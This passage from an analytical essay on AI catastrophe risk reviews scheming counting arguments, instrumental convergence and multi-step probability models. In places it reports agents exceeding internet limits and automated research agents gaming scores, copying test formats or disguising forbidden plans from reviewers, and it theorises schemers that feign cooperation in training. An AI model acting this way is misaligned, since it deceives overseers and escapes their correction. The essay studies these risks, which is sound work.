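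It isn't clear what this implies about the agents' aims. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. According to the technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If an agent mistook the internet for part of the exercise, clearer instructions might prevent that, but it is more worrying if the agent knew and carried on. The incidents are good evidence that the next generation of systems may exceed its limits when a task rewards it for doing so, but much weaker evidence about whether a system that could defeat its operators would want to.

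### Repairing a stronger model

If developers can reliably correct each generation of AI systems, its faults matter less for the next. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. Teams of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of misconduct in small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten included deception, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and checked its scores on several tests before trying again. A method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

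For all ten kinds of misconduct, the best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Methods the agents had optimised on only one test didn't generalise, which fits Steinhardt's condition that the training data should be varied.

Another of their experiments more closely matches the argument from short steps. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had received only some of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the pace between GPT-5 and Claude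 Fable 5. So a model can apparently help correct a slightly more capable successor, at least for faults that people already know how to measure.

These results are encouraging about the next generation, but Soares's imaginary company also had successful training results. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks, and they warn that their audits are only a proxy for how a model behaves in use. They rejected methods that made Opus 4.8 more aware of being tested, which guards against the most obvious way to pass the audits without improving, but a model that was already good at hiding its awareness might still pass.

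Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Others copied the format of a test into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of the methods reported in the paper came from the cheating attempts. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the 2.4% is a poor guide to agents that would try.

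They also worry about faults that are too rare or minor in today's models for anyone to have built a test for them, but that could become dangerous in more capable ones. They suggest training a model to predict each generation's failures from what was known about the previous one, using past generations as examples. People could score those predictions, and a good record would justify more confidence about the next generation than any single clean test. But the examples would all come from systems that could not have taken over, so even an excellent record would leave the forecaster's odds between A and B at 4 to 1.

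## Counting the goals an AI system could have

The forecaster's starting odds of 4 to 1 were invented. Some people try to find a better starting point by counting possible goals. They argue that most goals a capable system could have would lead it to fake cooperation during training, so a system that behaves well in training is probably faking. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X.

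### Carlsmith's two versions

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. He estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands how its developers are training it, and has learned from varied, long, real-world tasks by the standard methods of the time.

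Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. It might score well because it wants gold coins, because it wants something that nearly always comes with them, such as round gold objects, or because it wants the reward itself. It might also be a schemer that wants as many paperclips as possible for the rest of time, and collects coins so that its developers will leave its goals alone and eventually give it more freedom. A schemer could want staples or happiness instead, but only a few goals would make a system collect coins without scheming. According to the "strict counting argument", training will probably produce a schemer because more possible schemers than non-schemers would score highly.

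Carlsmith doesn't trust this inference. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob much prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide to where he had dinner. Training might likewise favour one kind of system as a whole. He gives more weight to a "hazy counting argument", in which he claims only that there seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal, and suspects that it may move him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously. His 25% is therefore an overall judgement that nobody could recalculate from a list of goals. It also allows for the possibility that scheming doesn't work. For instance, training might go on changing a schemer's goals even while the schemer plays along, which would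 remove much of the reason to scheme.

Carlsmith also shows how quickly training could overcome even a huge majority of schemers' goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemers' goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to cancel this advantage, and training a very large model might take more than a million. But training can only eliminate goals that lower the score, and a perfect schemer scores as well as an honest system. Carlsmith hopes that real schemers would score slightly worse, because they have to put effort into deciding to play along and checking whether they could get away with misbehaving.

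### The same count for overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply this reasoning to a question with a known answer. A neural network overfits if it learns its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network that does well on new examples has to compute something fairly specific, while one that overfits can give almost any outputs on them. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so training should nearly always produce one.

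One of their examples is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. It trained on 992 problems and generalised to new ones. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. An assignment picked at random from those that get the 992 training problems right would answer only about one new problem in 20,000 correctly. Wider networks usually do better on new examples, although the count implies that they should do worse because they can compute more functions.

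Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to overfit, meaning that they did well on the training examples and badly on others. The parameters of these networks (the numbers that training adjusts) were often similar to those of networks that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training passed many overfitting networks and arrived at one that got 98.5% of new examples right. Ordinary training clearly doesn't pick at random from the networks that fit the data.

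Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging on its own is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their parody is a good reason to reject the strict argument, but defeating an argument for a high credence doesn't establish a low one. Moving from Carlsmith's 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) requires evidence that is 333 times as probable if the system isn't scheming as if it is. Belrose and Pope do offer two arguments against scheming. The first is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on a subtle sign that it could escape. They also think that networks act like collections of shallower networks, which would be poor at chains of if-then reasoning. This second argument applies less to recent models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they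 answer. Together, the arguments seem to lower the probability of scheming, but it is hard to see how they add up to a factor of 333.

### Cubes and goals

Belrose and Pope object that both counts rely on the principle of indifference, which treats every possibility as equally likely. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrates the problem with this principle in *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long, and asks how likely the next cube is to have an edge of 1 cm or less.

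| Quantity that is equally likely to take any value | Full range | Range for a small cube | Chance of a small cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an edge | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

Each row describes the same cubes, and someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one row to another.

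Indifference does sometimes give the right answer. In van Fraassen's example of Buffon's needle, someone drops a needle on a floor marked with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If all positions and angles are equally likely, the needle will cross a line with probability 1/π, or about 32%, and people who have tried it got very close to this. Norton would look for what makes the assumption work here, presumably that tiny differences in how someone drops a needle lead to all positions and angles about equally often. Belrose and Pope similarly point out that the principle works for dice because people make them to land on each side equally often, but nobody designed AI training to choose all goals equally often.

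*Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (Shackel, 2007) examines a geometrical relative of the cube puzzle and identifies two ways to try to save the principle. One is to treat the puzzle as several different questions, each with its own answer. The other is to argue that it has a single answer once properly posed. Either way, indifference can't produce a probability until someone specifies the question more fully.

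A forecaster who counts goals faces the same choice as one who measures cubes:

| How she divides the possibilities | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|
| The system schemes or it doesn't | 1/2 |
| It wants the coins, wants something that goes with them, wants the reward, or schemes | 1/4 |
| Goals described in words, say 1,000 that lead to scheming and 3 that don't | 99.7% |
| Every possible way of behaving in new situations | almost 0 |
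| Every possible setting of the network's parameters | unknown |

The 1/4 equals Carlsmith's estimate only by coincidence. The row for behaviour repeats the count that failed for addition. Almost all the ways of responding to new situations are gibberish, and competent plots to seize power are a tiny fraction of them, as is competent help. The forecaster can't use behaviour in training instead, because a perfect schemer and an honest system behave identically there. Training actually adjusts parameter settings, and nobody knows how many of those lead to scheming.

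The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope quote, would apply the principle of indifference only to the quantity that explains the others. If the factory's machines set the length of an edge, and that length determines the area and volume, the forecaster should apply the principle to lengths. This rule would support counting goals if an AI system stored its goal in one place and had general machinery for pursuing whatever goal was stored there. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such systems, because it is usually more efficient to specialise a network for its tasks. They think of a goal as a way of summarising behaviour. For example, they deny that there is a precise fact about whether a frog that snaps at flies is after flies or small black dots.

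This seems harmless for frogs because the dots around them are often flies. But people ask about an AI system's goals because two goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training might lead to different behaviour later, when the system could win a struggle with its developers. Even if goals are only summaries of behaviour, the forecaster needs to know how the system would behave in that situation.

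### Counting programs instead of behaviours

Defenders of counting arguments reply that the parody counts the wrong things. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued for counting programs. Many programs can behave in the same way, and more programs follow a simple rule than a complex one because a simple rule leaves more of the program free to vary.

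The addition example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a program is a very long string of bits (zeros and ones), and all strings are equally likely. A program that stores a separate answer to each problem needs about 14.3 bits per answer, since 2^14.3 is about 20,000. To fit the training data, it needs the right bits for 992 answers, or about 14,200 bits in total, so at most one string in 2^14,200 does this. Now suppose that a program that really adds takes 1,000 bits, and that the computer ignores everything after them. One string in 2^1,000 begins with this program, which makes it about 2^13,200 times as common. The original count missed this because it counted correct addition as a single possibility, even though a vast number of strings carry it out.

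So a count over programs correctly predicts that networks will generalise, but it doesn't rule out scheming. A program that memorises has to store every training answer, but a schemer can work the answers out from a short rule, such as "give the developers what they want until you can win". The rule works with almost any long-term goal, so the bits that specify the schemer's goal can vary freely, while an honest system needs particular bits there. One commenter noted that "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and that a system that fills the gap with random bits will still have some goal.

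However, the schemer's rule also takes bits to specify. Suppose specifying the right goal takes 50 bits and the extra machinery for scheming takes s bits. Schemers are then 2^(50 − s) times as common as honest systems. If s is 40, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of scheming, and if s is 60, they are about 1,000 to 1 against. The commenter would expect a low s, because a system powerful enough to worry about must already be able to plan and deceive. That is plausible, but nobody has measured either number, and a 20-bit difference is enough to move the forecaster from near certainty of scheming to near certainty of honesty.

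### Simplicity and its language

The count over programs is a simplicity prior, which halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. This avoids treating all goals as equally likely, but the number of bits depends on the description language. The standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on some chosen idealised computer. Carlsmith notes that people often ignore the choice of computer, because any such computer can imitate any other with a fixed amount of extra code. He isn't sure that the extra code is negligible here, and the example above suggests it may not be. An extra 100 bits could change the odds between two goals by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

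Goodman's invented colour words raise the same problem. "Docile while weak" is a longer description than "docile" in English, but another language could have a short word for the first and need a whole clause for the second. Belrose and Pope make the related criticism that if "simple" means short in a language that gives short names to likely hypotheses, then "simple" is another word for "likely", and we can't use our ordinary sense of simplicity to find out what is likely.

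Carlsmith prefers to count how many of a network's parameters an algorithm uses, since training has a limited number to work with. He imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, any of which could serve as its goal. Picking one out takes at most 50 bits on average. If each bit uses one parameter, that is a twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. Even storing a whole concept as complex as honesty would take at most about a millionth of the model, and a schemer has to understand honesty anyway to fake it. By comparison, he supposes that deciding to play along takes a schemer at least ten steps of reasoning out of fewer than 10,000, or about 0.1% of its computation. He therefore guesses that scheming uses more of a model's resources than it saves, although he calls this a toy calculation of unclear relevance to real models.

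Those 50 bits are a tiny share of the model's capacity, but under a simplicity prior they multiply the odds by 2⁵⁰. Carlsmith reads Hubinger as assuming that the probability of training selecting a model depends on the model's simplicity. Carlsmith doesn't take this for granted, which explains much of their disagreement about simplicity. Because the assumption is about how training works, researchers could in principle test it by experiment.

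A very strong preference for simple goals could also give a system a goal unrelated to its training. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest possible long-term goal, a system trained only to collect gold coins might end up with that goal instead. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions and expects a schemer's goal to have more to do with its training. But if training does shape goals in this way, it would also be easier for a system to learn the goal its developers intended, since no goal is more prominent in training.

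Experiments provide some evidence about which goals training favours. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites one by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level. The system instead learned a simple rule, which was to go right. Putting the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although an astronomical number of other rules would also have fitted those levels. This is encouraging, but the system had no information about its own training and couldn't have schemed. Like the experiments on more recent models, the result doesn't show what training favours once faking is an option.

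### Drawing desires at random

The counting argument also assumes that power would help a system achieve most of the goals it could have. This is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different goals can be pursued by the same means, including staying in existence and acquiring resources. One way to test the thesis is to draw an agent's goals at random and calculate what the agent would choose.

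*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In the paper, agents "tend to" take an action if it is best under most reward functions, which are ways of scoring the situations an agent could be in. As an invented example, suppose that an agent can turn left to reach one outcome or turn right to choose among three others. If all rankings of the four outcomes are equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the agent's favourite is on the right and that it turns that way. The argument relies on a symmetry, in that swapping the outcome on the left with any of those on the right leaves the set of possible rankings unchanged. It concerns agents that always make the best choice for their goals, and the paper leaves systems that have learned their behaviour to future work.

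The 75% also depends on how the modeller counts outcomes. If being switched off counts as one outcome and staying on as a thousand, the best outcome under almost every randomly chosen goal will require staying on. But most goals concern the world, which could still go on in many ways after the system was switched off, although the system wouldn't choose among them.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow uses decision theory and includes this element of chance. He finds that even if an agent's desires are random, rational choice makes it more likely to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later.

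An invented example shows the bias against chance. An agent has ten options, and how much it likes each possible outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. Nine options have a certain outcome, and the tenth is a coin flip between two outcomes. The value of the coin flip is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high or very low than a single random number. The coin flip is therefore the best option only 3.6% of the time, instead of 10%, and the worst equally rarely. A system that lets people switch it off leaves what happens afterwards to them, which from its position is something like a random choice among a great many outcomes.

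These biases can conflict, because an action that keeps many choices open may also make the final outcome harder to predict. When a reader of his draft asked about such a case, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He also said that critics should object to how he spread probability over desires, since the rest was standard expected utility theory, but he asked what distribution they would use instead.

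In Gallow's model, how much an agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes any other. Real desires are rarely like this. A system that wants a world with a billion paperclips will probably like a world with one fewer almost as much. If the two results of the coin flip are similar enough for the agent to value them equally, the coin flip is as likely as any other option to be the best, and the bias disappears. A more realistic distribution could therefore weaken Gallow's results, though it could also strengthen them by giving more weight to desires that require a lot of resources. Either way, developers don't draw a system's desires at random, so the forecaster would still need to know how training changes the distribution.

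The bias towards preserving desires is also controversial for another reason. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality (choosing effective means to one's goals) doesn't require an agent to preserve those goals. If that is right, a rational system might let its developers retrain it. A goal-guarding schemer, which plays along in training so that its goals won't be changed, would then need some further reason to do so.

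A calculation about random goals might be correct and still not predict what agents do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would make an agent's goals more likely to succeed from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Agents have several goals, and they aren't always willing to sacrifice the rest for one. A million dollars would help most people get most of what they want, but very few rob banks, and many would refuse even if they were sure they wouldn't be caught. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to gain power. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is also about what agents will pursue, and counting the goals that power would serve can't settle that question without some account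 of what else the agents want.

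## Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Whether an AI system causes a catastrophe depends on more than its goals. Someone also has to build and deploy it, and the people who try to stop it have to fail. One way to estimate the probability of catastrophe is to list the steps that must all happen, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six steps

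Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses this method. It concerns AI systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy, and that can plan and understand how power would help them. He estimated the chance that such systems would take power from humanity by 2070 and permanently ruin its prospects.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith's estimate | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
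|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
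| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.8% | 12% |

The last two columns change each of the first five estimates by ten points, down in one column and up in the other. Few people could justify choosing 65% over 55% or 75%, but the products in the two columns differ by a factor of more than six. A ten-point change matters most where the estimate is low. Raising the third step from 40% to 50% lifts the original product to 6.4%, while raising the second from 80% to 90% lifts it only to 5.8%.

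Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10%. Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, found no published account of which steps had changed. Small changes to several steps could explain the increase, since multiplying the probability of each of the first five by 1.15 is enough to double the result.

### Whether splitting lowers the answer

In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter multiplied six numbers picked at random between 10% and 90%. Since 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%, someone who knew nothing about any of the steps would seem to have good evidence that catastrophe is unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, in August 2015 the journalist Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won.

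People are often reluctant to give very high probabilities, and this greatly lowers the result when six steps are multiplied together. A forecaster who never goes above 80% on any step can't get a product above about 26%. To reach 50%, she needs an average of about 89% per step.

Splitting a claim into steps doesn't lower its probability if a forecaster correctly estimates each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, but this is hard to do. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that two steps towards catastrophe each have a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and a forecaster who multiplies these chances gets 25%. The right answer is 41%, because if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, and the chance of the second step rises to 82%. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues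 (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, report that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this kind of dependence.

Another commenter on Bates's essay rejected the whole set-up because he thought Carlsmith's steps describe only one of many routes to catastrophe. Bates replied that anyone who thinks so should publish a rival model. A rival model would help, but the lack of one doesn't show that catastrophe couldn't happen by another route.

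### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) instead describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity could avoid being destroyed by AI. In a technical plateau, the science proves too difficult for anyone to build AI systems powerful enough to destroy us. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, people build such systems, but the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful control over our own lives, and the period considered is a few thousand years.

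Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Writing T, C, A and O for technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, and reading the vertical bar as "given that", the formula is

P(destruction) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail).

If each story has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues also calculate it for several imaginary forecasters:

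| Forecaster | T works | C works | A works | O works | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to their estimates for survival, which differ only by a factor of about 2.9. For someone who gives each survival story a 5% to 25% chance, the paper puts the chance of destruction at 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32%.

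Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because every story faces serious difficulties. AI is improving quickly and attracts a lot of money and talent. A ban needs worldwide agreement, but each country would gain by continuing to develop AI. Powerful AI systems may conflict with people over resources or over our attempts to control them. Oversight has to work for thousands of years, and small risks add up. If the chance of a fatal lapse is 1 in 1,000 each year, oversight has only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. For a 50% chance, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 4,300.

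Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance can keep the total at or below 5% only if she believes that alignment or oversight would save us at least 75% of the time if both plateaus failed. They call this quite a strong attitude, but their own moderate optimist already holds it, because she gives alignment and oversight 50% each, and 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 is 75%. The calculation shows what someone has to believe to reach a very low figure, but it doesn't establish 5% as a minimum.

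The moderate optimist's 6.25% also depends on the number of stories. The same default of 50% at each of Carlsmith's six steps gives 1.6%. The two models cover different periods and outcomes, but someone who answers "50%" to every question isn't taking those differences into account.

### When the layers depend on one another

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that 6.25% is too low even for someone who has no information about the layers. People will probably need AI to supervise powerful AI, and this fails if alignment has failed, because the supervising AI must itself be aligned. Grossi therefore divides the 50% chance that oversight succeeds equally between methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and keeps only the 25% for methods that don't. The chance of destruction becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%. Other oversight methods might rely on a ban, which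 has also failed by this stage. If he allows for these too, he keeps only a third of the 50%, and the result is 10.4%.

He describes the rise from 6.25% to 9.375% as roughly 33%, but it is 50%. There is a worse problem with the probabilities themselves. Suppose both plateaus have failed. Grossi gives alignment a 50% chance and assumes that if AI is aligned, AI-based oversight is certain to work. AI-based oversight must then have at least a 50% chance. But he also gives it half of a 50% chance, which is 25%. He has to drop one of these assumptions, and the answer depends on which he keeps:

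| Assumption he keeps | Chance that oversight works if alignment fails | Destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of all kinds has a 50% chance | 0% | 12.5% |
| Oversight has a 25% chance if alignment fails | 25% | 9.4% |
| The two kinds of oversight are equally likely and never overlap | 100% | 0% |

In the top row, aligned AI accounts for the whole 50%, leaving nothing for the cases where alignment fails. In the bottom row, each kind of oversight has a 50% chance, and together they cover every case. Grossi notes that his argument relies on the principle of indifference, which is controversial. Here the principle gives him several equal splits that can't all be true.

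His underlying point about dependence is good, but it isn't an objection to the formula, because the 50% that Cappelen and colleagues use for oversight is already the chance that it works given that alignment has failed. Dependence matters because a forecaster may have the wrong situation in mind when she picks that number. She might picture helpful AI systems doing the monitoring and forget that she has already assumed there aren't any.

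Grossi also describes how pursuing one kind of safety could undermine another. In his scenario, governments respond to a serious accident by trying to ban advanced AI, and research funding falls sharply. A powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people understand it less well than they would have without the ban. He compares this with nuclear power, where one could argue that the reaction to accidents slowed research into safer reactors and left older ones in use. A forecaster can include this in the formula by averaging over futures in which a ban was tried and failed and futures in which nobody tried one, but someone deciding whether to campaign for a ban needs to consider those futures separately.

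### Sampling the uncertainty in each step

Every step so far has had a single number, although nobody is sure what the numbers should be. Bates, whose background is in health economics, tried to include this uncertainty. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's steps to assume that somebody invents AGI and to exclude cases where people deliberately order it to do something catastrophic. The average probability for each step ranged from 57%, for power-seeking that grows until it disempowers humanity, to 97%, for strong incentives to build AGI. Multiplying the averages for all the steps gave 18.7%.

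He then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method in 2018 to explain why we see no alien civilisations.) About half of the simulated results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher. Bates's best estimate, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability.

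A smaller case from the forum discussion shows why the average and the median differ. Suppose each of two steps has a chance of either 3% or 33%, with equal probability. The four possible products are 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.9%. Their median is 0.99%, but their arithmetic mean is 3.2%, because the one high value pulls it up. A low chance at either step makes the whole product small, however high the other chance is, because multiplying by a probability never raises the product. With six steps, a low draw is more likely, and most results are far below the average.

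Several commenters objected to the 1.6%. If the simulations represent worlds we might be living in, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean, as they did for Freitas-Groff's reference classes, and that mean is 9.65%. The 5% of simulated worlds where the risk is at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to that mean, which is already more than 1.6.

Another commenter noticed that the simulation isn't needed to find the mean. When the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Bates checked this and got 9.74%, with the small difference probably due to missing answers. The survey can produce many other figures too:

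| How to combine the answers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ask people directly for the overall risk | 23.2% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Take the arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
| Mix people's answers at random, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |
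| The same, after removing the lowest 10% of answers | about 7% |

So a few very low answers strongly affect the headline figure. A commenter asked whether Bates had also removed the highest answers in the last calculation, which would make the test fairer.

Mixing the answers can combine a pessimist's answer for one step with an optimist's answer for the next. Suppose one person in ten gives very low answers to all three steps of a model. Only 10% of the respondents then believe the risk is very low, but 27% of the random mixtures contain at least one of that person's answers. Bates acknowledges that his method breaks down if the steps are correlated. Of the ten people he counted who gave at least one answer below 10%, five gave more than one such answer. He accepts this as some evidence of correlation, but not enough to change his conclusion.

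The method also treats disagreement between people as if it were uncertainty about the world. One commenter imagined a respondent who thinks our survival depends on a fair coin, and another who thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy (a 99% chance of survival) or very hard (1%). Both answer "50%", so the simulation gets the same input from each. Almost everyone in the survey put the risk above 1.6%. Bates says this is because they made the mistake of giving single numbers, when uncertainty pulls the product down. But a person's credence should already average over the things she is unsure about, so her uncertainty doesn't lower it further. Accounting for an unknown that several steps share, such as the difficulty of alignment, raises the answer, as in the earlier example where 25% became 41%.

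Bates has a better argument for looking at the whole distribution. He imagines buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, then learning that the risk is 50% if a certain electrician did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. The owner should find out who did it before spending much on insurance. Similarly, learning whether AI risk is high or low would be very useful, and Bates thinks the most informative question is whether people could contain an AGI that tried to take over. But an owner who has to insure the house today, without knowing who did the wiring, should still use 10%. Anna, with her wide but precise credence, would do the same.

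### Possibilities that nobody has listed

All these calculations leave out anything that nobody thought of. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, describes a neglected survival story in which there are many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned, and none can take control because the others would stop it. Perhaps for much the same reason, no single human has ever been able to subdue everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues count such a stable conflict as an extreme case of oversight. Dung replies that even if the definition includes this case, a forecaster who wasn't thinking of it when she chose her number for oversight has probably made the chance of destruction too high.

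Dung concludes that multiplying the chances of Carlsmith's steps gives a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe, because a catastrophe could also happen in some other way. Multiplying the chances that each survival story fails gives an upper bound, because humanity could also survive in some other way. Dung suggests using both, and adds that if the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. This is sensible, provided that both bounds concern the same outcome and period. Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% don't, so they can't serve as the two ends of a range. The products are also bounds only if the chances for the individual steps are right.

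Cappelen and colleagues mention that "other survival stories" could be added to their four. This would be a catch-all hypothesis, covering all the possibilities nobody has listed. In Grossi's example, a forecaster gives the catch-all a 50% chance of saving humanity if the other four stories fail, which lowers the chance of destruction from 6.25% to 3.1%. If she then learns that the catch-all contains four separate stories and gives each of those 50%, the chance of destruction falls to 6.25% × 0.5⁴, or 0.39%.

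She didn't have to change her answer. If she had had good grounds for giving the catch-all 50%, she could have kept that figure by giving each of the four stories about 16%. But she wrote 50% only because she knew nothing, and she did the same again after dividing the possibilities differently, like someone who switches from the edges of van Fraassen's cubes to their volumes.

For a listed story, she can look for evidence, such as how well past bans have worked or how often developers detect misbehaviour. She doesn't know what to look for with the catch-all, and she can't use Bayes' rule because she can't say how probable any observation would be if an unlisted story were true. Dung similarly argues that nobody can estimate the chance of a collection of scenarios without a concrete idea of what it contains. Grossi adds that people have been bad at foreseeing what technologies would lead to.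 Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones.

A forecaster could check how often earlier lists of possibilities left out what actually happened. That would give her some evidence, but she would have to decide which lists resemble hers. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give a number or even a range for destruction, only a number that depends on the catch-all. If c is the chance that an unlisted story saves us once the other four have failed, the moderate optimist's answer is 6.25% × (1 − c). The 6.25% is still an upper bound, but the model is consistent with a true figure close to zero. Some philosophers take this kind of ignorance as a reason for imprecise credences.

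Forecasters can also try to make the catch-all smaller. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes that one group regularly write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. An American terrorism insurance programme already does something like this. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

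The expected yearly loss from a scenario is its estimated frequency multiplied by its average damage. For example, a hypothetical event that happens once in 500 years and costs $100 billion adds $200 million a year. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, an analyst who doesn't speculate notices only a fraction of such losses. If that fraction is a quarter, she underestimates the yearly loss by $150 million.

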